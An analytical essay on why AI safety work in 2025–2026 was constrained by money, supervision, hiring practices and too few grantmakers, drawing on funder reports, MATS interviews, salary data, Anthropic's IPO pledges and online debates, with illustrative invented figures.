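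Open Philanthropy was also spending more. In early 2025 it published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited proposals for technical research and made about $40 million available, nearly two-thirds of what McAleese had recorded it giving to AI safety in 2024. But Good Ventures could not keep increasing its giving indefinitely. In March, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fitted its founders' plan to give away their fortune. Further growth would have to come increasingly from other donors.

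In October 2025, shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy publicly asked for such donors. According to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it could typically recommend grants to them that did two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Some of these grants were for recipients that Good Ventures had chosen not to support, such as certain conservative policy groups. Others needed a particular kind of donor. For example, an organisation working on European policy benefits from visibly European money.

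Many strong grantees also wanted to get less than half their income from any one source. Suppose such a group limits Good Ventures to half its budget and has raised $1 million elsewhere. It can accept only $1 million from Good Ventures. If another donor gives $100,000, the group can accept $100,000 more from Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy also acknowledged its own mistakes. It had been slow to act on its view that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and was glad that an independent fund had supported some of that work in the meantime. A field with several large funders would have depended less on one organisation acting quickly.

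Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors on AI safety and wanted more, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound attractive. It didn't publish the calculation behind its range, which is also relative to Good Ventures' last dollar. If every part of the field were equally short of money, a new donor could do no better than Good Ventures. An advantage of two to five times therefore suggests that the existing money was badly spread. The advantage would be just as large if Good Ventures had more money than it could use well.

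The article argued that the total was too small by comparing it with funding for climate change, which received about $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023. It estimated that this was around 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the field. That is four to seven times McAleese's total for the same year, presumably because Open Philanthropy counted much more policy work and field-building. Neither figure measures how many good projects went without money. A small field can have all the money it can use, so donors would learn more about whether AI safety has enough from a list of the strong proposals that funders turned down.

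## Why do organisations with money struggle to hire?

Many AI safety organisations that can afford another employee still can't find one they want. MATS has interviewed employers twice to learn whom they are looking for. In early 2024 its staff held 31 anonymous conversations, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. From these, yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), sorted researchers into three types. (Yams is a username.)

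Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and often start new lines of research. Iterators are experimenters who run tests quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators. The safety teams at AI companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. Small nonprofits had usually formed around one Connector's ideas and rarely wanted another. Those with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and their founders could manage the staff themselves. Organisations approaching 20 staff badly needed Amplifiers. MATS had started the project to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders, which yams and colleagues found only partly accurate. The claim applied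 mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed people skills more than new ideas.

By late 2025 employers were instead complaining that there were plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, even when there was money for salaries, according to 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS. Employers still preferred Iterators for their current technical work, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

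It is hard to tell how much changed between the two studies, because MATS chose the interviewees both times and reported general impressions without counting how many people held each view. The second group also included more people from policy. Supervision may have become scarcer because fellowships had grown so quickly, or Teichman may have asked about it more. When a reader asked whether anybody had checked how well the 2024 findings held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally done so, but that the three types still seemed useful to him. He said companies still wanted Iterators but now looked for ones with exceptional judgement about which research to do.

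MATS has an interest in these findings because it trains researchers and asked for donations at the end of both reports. The 2024 result suited MATS well, since it regarded Iterators as the easiest type to identify, train and place. The 2025 result is more believable because it is less convenient for an organisation that mostly trains juniors. Some of the 2025 report's remedies suit MATS better, because they would give fellowships a larger role in employers' hiring.

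### How scarce supervision limits hiring

Suppose 200 senior researchers work outside the AI companies, and each can supervise three juniors at a time. A junior needs three years of supervision before working independently. The seniors have 600 places between them, and a third of those come free each year, so they can take on 200 new juniors a year. With S seniors, k places each and T years of supervision, the yearly intake is

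Sk/T = 200 × 3/3 = 200

Research fellowships may produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. On these invented numbers, at most one in ten could get a supervised place outside the companies, even if donors offered to pay every salary. The next table shows the long-run intake if conditions change.

| Change | Calculation | New juniors a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 3/3 | 200 |
| 50 seniors leave for AI companies | 150 × 3/3 | 150 |
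| Each senior can supervise four juniors | 200 × 4/3 | 267 |
| Juniors need only two years | 200 × 3/2 | 300 |
| 50 seniors leave, and juniors need only two years | 150 × 3/2 | 225 |

The seniors who leave may supervise people at their new employers, so the whole field could lose fewer places than the nonprofits do.

The number of seniors also depends on how many juniors the field trained earlier. If a quarter of the 200 juniors who finish training each year become good supervisors, the field gains 50 seniors a year. If 30 seniors leave in a year, the total grows by 20, and it shrinks only if more than 50 leave.

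Money can help if it pays for someone to take over part of the supervision. For example, a research manager on $200,000 a year might handle enough planning and people management for five seniors to take one more junior each. Forty such managers would cost $8 million a year and create 200 places, at $40,000 per place on top of the junior's salary. Large funders could afford that, but finding 40 good managers would be difficult because they are Amplifiers, and growing organisations were already struggling to find those in 2024.

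### Why employers become so selective

Scarce supervision also affects whom an employer will accept. An employer able to supervise one more person could bring in six researchers who each need six months of guidance, one after another, in the time it takes to train one junior who needs three years. A junior who turns out badly also takes up supervision that someone better could have had, and the employer may mind that more than the wasted salary.

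According to MATS, employers want people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately. They put the most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trust. Ordinary academic references don't help them much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship can be too short to show whether a researcher can work well without close supervision.

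Each employer's caution about hiring juniors is reasonable, but juniors don't become senior staff if nobody trains them. An employer that trains someone for three years may then lose them to a company that pays more and benefits from training it didn't fund. Nonprofits will therefore probably train fewer people than the field needs unless donors pay for it.

A 2024 Rethink Priorities survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism gives a rough idea of when an employer would rather leave a post empty. The leaders were asked how much money would make up for not filling a typical post, and their average answers were $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. On average, they valued hiring their second choice for a senior post at almost $1 million more than leaving it empty. For a junior post, the median value of the second choice was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought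 might be about the cost of making a hire.

An employer that loses its favourite junior candidate may sensibly hire nobody. It is harder to explain why a senior post stays empty, because the second choice should still be well worth hiring. Either no one acceptable applied, or the employer failed to recognise those who did. The survey is weak evidence about the dollar amounts, though. Some of the largest answers were hundreds of times the smallest, several leaders found the questions too difficult, and most of the leaders didn't run AI safety organisations.

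Some of the larger organisations Teichman spoke to had internal rules that limited the number of staff, so teams that had the capacity to grow weren't allowed to. This problem is separate from supervision and from a lack of candidates.

### Operations, policy and leadership

Employers report similar trouble outside research. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the course provider BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't insist on years of experience in AI safety, which few people have, and would accept an excellent record on similar work elsewhere. BlueDot concluded that capable outsiders mainly needed knowledge of the field and recommended its own free course, so it too had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

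The shortage seems to be worse for generalists, the people who run operations, programmes and teams. In 2026 two organisations launching a training programme for generalists said research posts often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often drew no more than five. They counted about seven programmes for people outside research, with around 300 participants that year. The organisations drew these numbers largely from their own experience and from employers they knew, and used them to help make the case for the new programme.

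Two experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field looked into why organisations with money struggled to hire that year. They approached about 20 organisations, and their first findings came from seven interviews and one written reply. Nearly everyone said that people usually got these jobs through personal connections. There seemed to be plenty of keen juniors, but few people with long experience of running organisations, dealing with governments or managing staff. Several interviewees thought a good senior outsider could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas a young insider would need years to gain that kind of experience. They disagreed about research managers, and one thought the job required a background close to research.

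The same interviews show how a lack of experienced operations staff makes later hires less useful. One organisation had existed for six years without keeping records of how it made decisions, so a new employee had to ask one former employee after another. But a leader at a small research organisation had just filled an operations post through a referral and no longer considered hiring a serious problem. The sample is too small to show which experience is more common.

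For policy jobs, Teichman's interviewees mostly wanted direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress's work differed from the executive branch's. Reading can teach some of this, but not how to build relationships across party lines or tell when a proposal has a chance. Many jobs also require the employee to live in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. A higher salary can persuade candidates to move, but it doesn't help if they lack the required citizenship.

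The evidence on how many policy posts stay empty is poor. Yams and colleagues left policy organisations out of their analysis because they had too little data, and Teichman interviewed only a few people from them. The fullest public account of what these employers want seems to date from 2023.

Evidence on founders and chief executives is weaker still. In Rethink Priorities' survey, leaders rated leadership and strategy the most valuable skills to recruit for, at 6.8 out of 7, but they were thinking of effective altruism as a whole. A shortage of leaders can also be hard to notice. If a chief executive leaves and a researcher takes over out of duty, the organisation has one fewer researcher and may have a poor manager, but it has no vacancy to count. Some people in the field report long searches for leaders, but incubators, which help founders start organisations, haven't published figures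 showing that they lack good applicants.

### What AI tools do to junior jobs

Employers told Teichman that AI was changing whom they wanted to hire. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features. Experienced engineers were much better at using these tools. They noticed when the AI wrote badly designed code and told it how to improve the design, while juniors often accepted the code, and somebody else had to rewrite it.

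These employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work that others had planned, and more people who could choose a research question, judge results, deal with other people and direct several AI systems at once.

 

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) similarly forecasts that as managing AI systems becomes a larger part of research, people with good research intuition and management experience will probably gain the most.

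Giving juniors' work to AI could make the shortage of seniors worse. In the example above, suppose employers give AI half of juniors' work and take on 100 juniors a year instead of 200. Three years later, only 25 people a year would become supervisors. If 30 seniors still left each year, the number of supervisors would start to fall. AI tools could also ease the shortage by answering questions that juniors would otherwise take to seniors. If that shortened training from three years to two, the same 200 seniors could take on 300 juniors a year. Teichman's interviewees emphasised the first effect, but they were describing their impressions and expectations, and employers' predictions in 2024 about future needs disagreed with each other.

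### Would higher pay fill the posts?

An employer that can't find senior staff may be paying less than its competitors. By March 2026, Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares in the company. An earlier version offered $315,000 to $340,000. OpenAI advertised a safety research job at up to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

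Some nonprofits can come close to these salaries. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base pay is competitive with the top AI companies'. In 2026, METR's advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000, about the same range as Anthropic's. A METR advert online in 2025 offered $158,000 to $276,000, though perhaps for a different kind of job.

The pay gap is larger once equity is included. Epoch AI roughly estimates that ordinary researchers at leading AI companies receive about $1 million a year in total, and that the best-paid receive more than $30 million. Even the lower figure is twice the top of METR's range. Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They suggest that such offers may lead experts on modest salaries to reconsider their careers.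 Most AI safety nonprofits pay less than METR, and the small organisations BlueDot spoke to couldn't match large technology companies even on salary.

In a 2026 advert for a research post at $250,000 to $450,000, METR said it was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. This suggests that such people are hard to attract even at $450,000, and that low salaries aren't the whole problem, though METR hasn't published how long its posts stay open.

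Higher pay might do more to keep seniors than to find new ones. Giving each of the 200 seniors in the example another $150,000 a year would cost donors $30 million a year, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. If this stopped 20 seniors a year from leaving, and they all stayed, the field would have 60 more seniors after three years, at a yearly cost of $500,000 per extra senior. Those 60 could supervise 180 juniors. The gain would be smaller if they would have done equally good safety work, and supervised as many people, at the companies.

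Rethink Priorities' survey also gives employers a reason to raise senior pay in particular. The median leader valued senior staff four to five times as much as junior staff, and Rethink Priorities thought the difference in pay at many organisations was probably smaller than that.

### Slow hiring and unclear standards

Employers may also be losing good people through poor recruitment. The two professionals who had studied generalists later spoke to 18 experienced people trying to enter AI safety and seven people involved in hiring. The 18 had an average of about 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

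One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included several interviews, a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant reached the final interview and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Several had trouble finding out what employers wanted, and seven reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep trying.

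Most of these people had responded to an article about hiring problems, so they may not be typical. The employers' accounts are more informative, but they conflict. One employer regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready for the next stage, which suggests that good people were available. Another found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Applicants were also using AI to tailor their résumés so closely to the job that employers couldn't trust the résumés.

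Money could fix much of this. Employers could pay professional recruiters or share the early stages of a search with each other. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship does. At the $3,850 a week that IBTimes UK reports for Anthropic's safety fellowship, ten such trials would cost $154,000, about a tenth of the value leaders put on filling a senior post. But the trials would take 40 weeks of supervision, roughly a quarter of what one junior needs in three years. Teichman's interviewees also wanted mentors' assessments in a standard format, which would take much less time than trials.

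### How much commitment should employers demand?

Many employers want candidates who already care about AI risk. BlueDot's hiring managers looked for people who could explain in their own words why the work mattered and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected that belief. This preference makes sense for work that is hard to check, such as choosing research questions, but less so for accounting, and organisations often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field.

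The disagreement is mainly about jobs such as programme manager or head of operations. The organisations behind the new programme for generalists argued that these jobs require real commitment and a detailed understanding of AI safety. But in 2024, yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little previous exposure to the field, and that such people were plentiful in the wider job market. If that is right, employers' requirements cause some of the shortage.

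Employers can also mistake a candidate's unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of concern about AI safety. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. A public health manager who worries about AI might fail such questions, and someone who doesn't care much could pass them after a year of going to the field's conferences. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned what they needed within weeks and greatly improved how the organisation worked.

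A single success doesn't show that outsiders usually do well, and a larger budget doesn't help an employer work out which requirements it can drop. Donors could make it less risky to find out by paying for an experienced outsider's first six months, on the condition that the employer judges the person by their work.

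## Why can large sums go unspent while some projects lack funding?

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants that year. In 2025 it had published AI grants worth about $400 million, including policy work, field-building and technical research. Other funders were growing too. The table uses a mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders. The digest is based on public information, with estimates filling many gaps.

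| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |
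| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | 1 |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Manifund is an online platform for small grants. Lightcone Commons is a new fund that pools money from several donors.

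These funders gave about $541 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.78 billion in 2026, more than three times as much. Some of the 2026 figures are very rough, and some money may be counted twice because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, but the errors would have to be huge to cancel out the growth. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the digest doubled that increase to estimate the full year. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give $1 billion to all its causes, and $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety.

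### Anthropic's promised money

Anthropic's staff and founders could eventually give far more than any of these funders. Anthropic (2026) filed for a public share offering on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, *Forbes* estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By November, the company had become so much more valuable that the same 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

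Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' share donations. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each one donated by newer employees. The table's figures for the fund, the employees and the match come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports estimates by TechCrunch.

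| Source | Promised | What must happen before a charity can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | $112 billion | The founders keep their pledges and choose recipients |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | The fund chooses recipients and gives or sells its shares |
| Employees | About $23 billion | Employees keep their pledges and become free to transfer their shares |
| Company match | About $53 billion | Employees donate first, and Anthropic then adds its shares |

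Little of this was available in November. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), but many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders' pledges are voluntary and can be revoked. The value of all these promises also depends on the share price. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no legal deadline for passing the money on. Each year, more than a third of these accounts in the United States make no grants.

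The amount committed to particular work was much smaller still. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, about 0.25% of the fund's value. Nobody knows how much of the rest will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go there, but global health and animal welfare charities also hope for some of it.

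Some groups may receive little money however much Anthropic's staff donate. On the first day of trading, protesters outside the company's headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. People whose wealth comes from Anthropic seem unlikely to be the main funders of a campaign against its business.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

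Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, thinks money goes unspent mainly because there are too few people to direct it. Writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he said a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, he said, that money would usually go unspent for another year. He was advertising jobs on his team, so he had a reason to make them sound important.

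Julian Hazell had made a similar argument after two and a half years on the same team. In March 2026 he estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the estimate is right, giving away $1.78 billion in a year would mean $30 million to $59 million per full-time grantmaker.

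Hazell's account of his own work is better evidence than that ratio. He gives no figure, but he regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that might well have met its standards, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team also offers some evidence that hiring helps a funder give more. The team roughly tripled in size over a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If good projects had been running out, the additional grants should have done less good per dollar. But hiring wasn't the only cause of the increase, because Coefficient Giving had also decided to spend faster and had published a large call for proposals. The team was also judging its own work.

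Suppose one hire moves $30 million that would otherwise wait a year. The benefit is only the value the delay would have lost, because the money could still be granted the following year. If a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as one granted today, after allowing for interest, that loss is equivalent to $6 million. If the staff shortage lasts and the money waits three years, the loss at the same yearly rate is nearly $15 million. Either figure would easily justify a grantmaker's salary. People who expect AI companies to automate their own research within a year or two would estimate a larger loss from delay.

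### Why finding founders takes so long

Coefficient Giving renews grants to existing groups and responds to new proposals, and it also tries to create organisations that nobody has proposed. In this "active grantmaking", staff choose a gap in the field, outline a project to fill it, look for someone to run it and help that person start. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include a trusted scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an AI agreement.

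The search takes much more staff time per dollar than reading an application, partly because it can fail after months of work. The following figures are invented to show the difference.

| | Hours per attempt | Attempts that lead to a grant | Size of grant | Hours per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a grant | 40 | All | $2 million | 20 |
| Answering an application | 20 | One in four | $1 million | 80 |
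| Finding a founder | 200 | One in two | $1 million | 400 |

With 1,600 working hours a year, one grantmaker could renew $80 million of grants, make $20 million of new grants from applications, or start $4 million of new projects.

Muehlhauser said his team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time for these searches. That seems a strange decision for a funder with money to spare. In the example, each grantmaker who switched from reviewing applications to searching for founders would leave $16 million more unspent.

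Searching for a founder while ordinary applications go unfunded can still be the right decision, because the unspent money keeps most of its value. If a dollar does 80% as much good next year, funding an ordinary $1 million application now instead of waiting gains the equivalent of $200,000. The application takes 80 hours of work, so the gain is $2,500 an hour. A founder search takes 400 hours per $1 million granted, so it must gain $1 million over waiting to match that rate. The new project therefore has to do 1.8 times as much good per dollar as the ordinary application. If unspent money were worthless next year, the new project would have to do five times as much good.

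Outsiders can't easily judge whether these projects are that good. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, called this the key question for anyone considering a grantmaking job and said he hadn't seen convincing evidence. Muehlhauser reported strong success, including with founders from outside his team's network, but didn't name the organisations they had built. Hazell said that many of the most impressive results he knew of were too sensitive to describe.

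### Why well-known groups still need money

The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the claim that money was going unspent because there were too few grantmakers. He could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo, MATS, Palisade (which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models) and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). He offered the list only as an example and hadn't examined the organisations' budgets closely.

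Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he sometimes evaluates applications. Its temporary evaluators study applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation could still need money for several reasons. The table shows which of these reasons another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could address.

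| Why the organisation still needs money | Would another grantmaker help? |
|---|---|
| It wants more of its budget from other funders | No, it needs other donors |
| Its extra work would be useful but falls below the funding bar | No, unless the bar comes down |
| It had a grant recently, and nobody has time to examine its new needs | Yes |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

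So only half of his reasons support the claim in his post. He didn't say how common each reason was, and he declined to discuss particular groups. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps with smaller sums than he had in mind.

Alexander's examples show that a lack of grantmakers is probably not the whole explanation, but they don't show that Coefficient Giving could easily spend its money well. Together the five groups would take $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give from Good Ventures in 2026. Alexander also claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm, while Coefficient Giving compares each grant with other uses of the money.

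His argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund is less convincing, because a quick review may work well for some grants and badly for others. Many of the fund's recipients had already received money from Coefficient Giving, so its evaluators were often reviewing groups that someone else had investigated. The fund's 89 grants in 2025 averaged about $390,000, compared with $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's published AI grants. Its evaluators also choose among applicants, so they don't have to find a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

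Muehlhauser knew things that made him doubt some of the fund's choices, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same ones. But he gave no examples, and neither side compared how the grants had turned out. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund why it hadn't given each group more. The fund could then support good groups that were only waiting in a queue, and examine more closely those whose work Coefficient Giving doubted.

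### Why not hire more of them?

Muehlhauser wrote that when a strong candidate turned down a job, Coefficient Giving often hired nobody instead. Robi Rahman asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that many runners-up didn't meet the standard for the role, and that managers had too little time to spend on people who might not work out.

Recent graduates can do the job, though. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school who, within 18 months, had directed large sums and helped shape strategy. But without more experienced managers, the team could hire only a limited number of such people. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore partly a shortage of managers, which research organisations also face. Rahman argued that Coefficient Giving should hire more managers.

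The recruitment annoyed many readers. Muehlhauser said the deadline had moved to 24 May because there weren't enough applications. A commenter later posted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary. That doesn't follow, since most of the applicants may have been unsuitable. But readers had reason to complain that the appeal was vague. Alexander had stopped urging apparently suitable friends to apply for such posts, because organisations asked desperately for people and then rejected thousands of them. According to the email, successful candidates stood out for their knowledge of the field, ideas for grants and reasoning in a short assignment. Stating these criteria at the start might have saved some people the effort of applying.

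Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, there are fewer than three organisations for each grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb thought 1,400 was too low. More importantly, cb said the right comparison was with people who could work in the field if somebody funded them, because grantmakers spend much of their time bringing such people in. Abramovitch replied that if there was plenty of money but too few projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

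The available figures give some support to both. Coefficient Giving published 226 AI grants in 2025 and had about 70 staff working on AI in 2026, or roughly three grants per person, though many of the 70 don't investigate grants. Its technical team had only three grant investigators in November 2025 for more than $140 million of grants that year. A funder can have a serious shortage on one team even if it seems to have plenty of staff overall.

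### What leaders said at the 2026 summit

Many leaders in the field appear to agree that people are scarcer than money, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

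The survey covered how likely a catastrophe was, when very capable AI would arrive and which problems deserved more resources, but not whether the field was shorter of people or money. The claim that talent was the binding constraint came from a separate summary of attendees' memos, which listed it as a point of broad consensus without giving the number of memos that made it. Claude wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked it by hand.

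Survey respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy were among the most popular choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research. Lobbying is among the hardest activities for private foundations to fund, so the work these leaders most wanted to expand may be short of money while technical research has plenty.

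Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organisers had gathered these opinions. He said they had chosen participants partly for their shared views, encouraged them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as what the field's leaders thought. He guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

The organisers accepted that the guest list reflected the meeting's focus on existential risk. They thought the reading had influenced people less than Kulveit suggested, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter said this didn't answer the criticism, because several groups worried about the same risks, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, have quite different views.

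Kulveit was mainly criticising the ranking of risks, but his objection applies even more strongly to the claim about talent. People invited to a meeting for leaders have probably already found money for their work. Someone who couldn't raise enough to start an organisation is less likely to be there to report a lack of funding.

### Ways to move the money faster

Hiring more grantmakers has the best evidence behind it, but funders have to find and train them, and some of the people they hire would otherwise have run projects or done research. Peter Slattery suggested letting more people start by making very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who chose well. That would give funders evidence of a candidate's judgement before hiring them, but it would take a while because the first grants need time to succeed or fail.

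In regranting, a funder lets selected outsiders give away part of its money on their own judgement. Manifund, which works this way, can complete a grant in days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million with the equivalent of one full-time employee. That is at least as much money per employee as Coefficient Giving moved, although the comparison doesn't count the time Manifund's regrantors spent. But the grants averaged only about $26,000, and giving away $1 billion at that size would take around 39,000 grants. Regranting therefore looks more useful for funding individuals and new projects than for spending the largest fortunes.

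Larger renewals would suit established groups better. For example, if a funder renews grants to 100 organisations every year and each renewal takes 60 hours, switching to two-year grants would save 3,000 hours a year, nearly two grantmakers' time. But the funder would have fewer chances to stop supporting a group that was doing badly. Larger renewals also wouldn't help groups trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving.

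Lightcone Commons is trying to make pooled funding faster. Oliver Habryka announced it in 2026 with initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. It uses the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but with less work for applicants and evaluators. Its first deadline was 23 August, with recommendations due on 23 October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 applications closed between April and July, and it planned to announce recommendations between September and November.

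Lightcone Commons also plans four rounds a year, so a group that misses one should wait only about three months for the next. Its expected $20 million in 2026 is about 1% of the funders' combined plans. It is too new for anyone to know whether faster decisions are also good ones.

Funders could also accept projects that do less good per dollar, which would help groups whose extra work is useful but just misses the current standard. The case for this is stronger if tens of billions of dollars from Anthropic's staff and founders are about to arrive, because money saved for later would then do less good. But if funders spend as though that money were certain and Anthropic's share price collapses, new organisations could be left without funding, as FTX's grantees were in 2022.

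Funders could instead investigate each grant less thoroughly. A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this rather than hire. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders already required less rigorous investigations than they had a year earlier.

Whether that is wise depends on how many proposals are waiting and how much damage a bad grant does. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a careful investigation takes 80 hours and is right 90% of the time, while a quick one takes 20 hours and is right 75% of the time. In 1,600 hours, a grantmaker can investigate 20 proposals carefully and fund nine good ones and one bad one, or investigate 80 quickly and fund 30 good ones and ten bad ones.

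Quick checks therefore do more good unless a bad grant does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a good grant does good. A bad grant that only wastes money wouldn't come close to that, but one that helps a reckless company build more powerful AI might. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

Quick checks have this advantage, however, only when there are 80 proposals. With only 20, a funder using quick checks would find seven or eight good projects instead of nine, and would fund more bad ones. Muehlhauser's team has a queue of renewals and expansions, and deciding on these faster could release money soon. But for many of the gaps it most wants to fill, the team has hardly any good applications to speed up.
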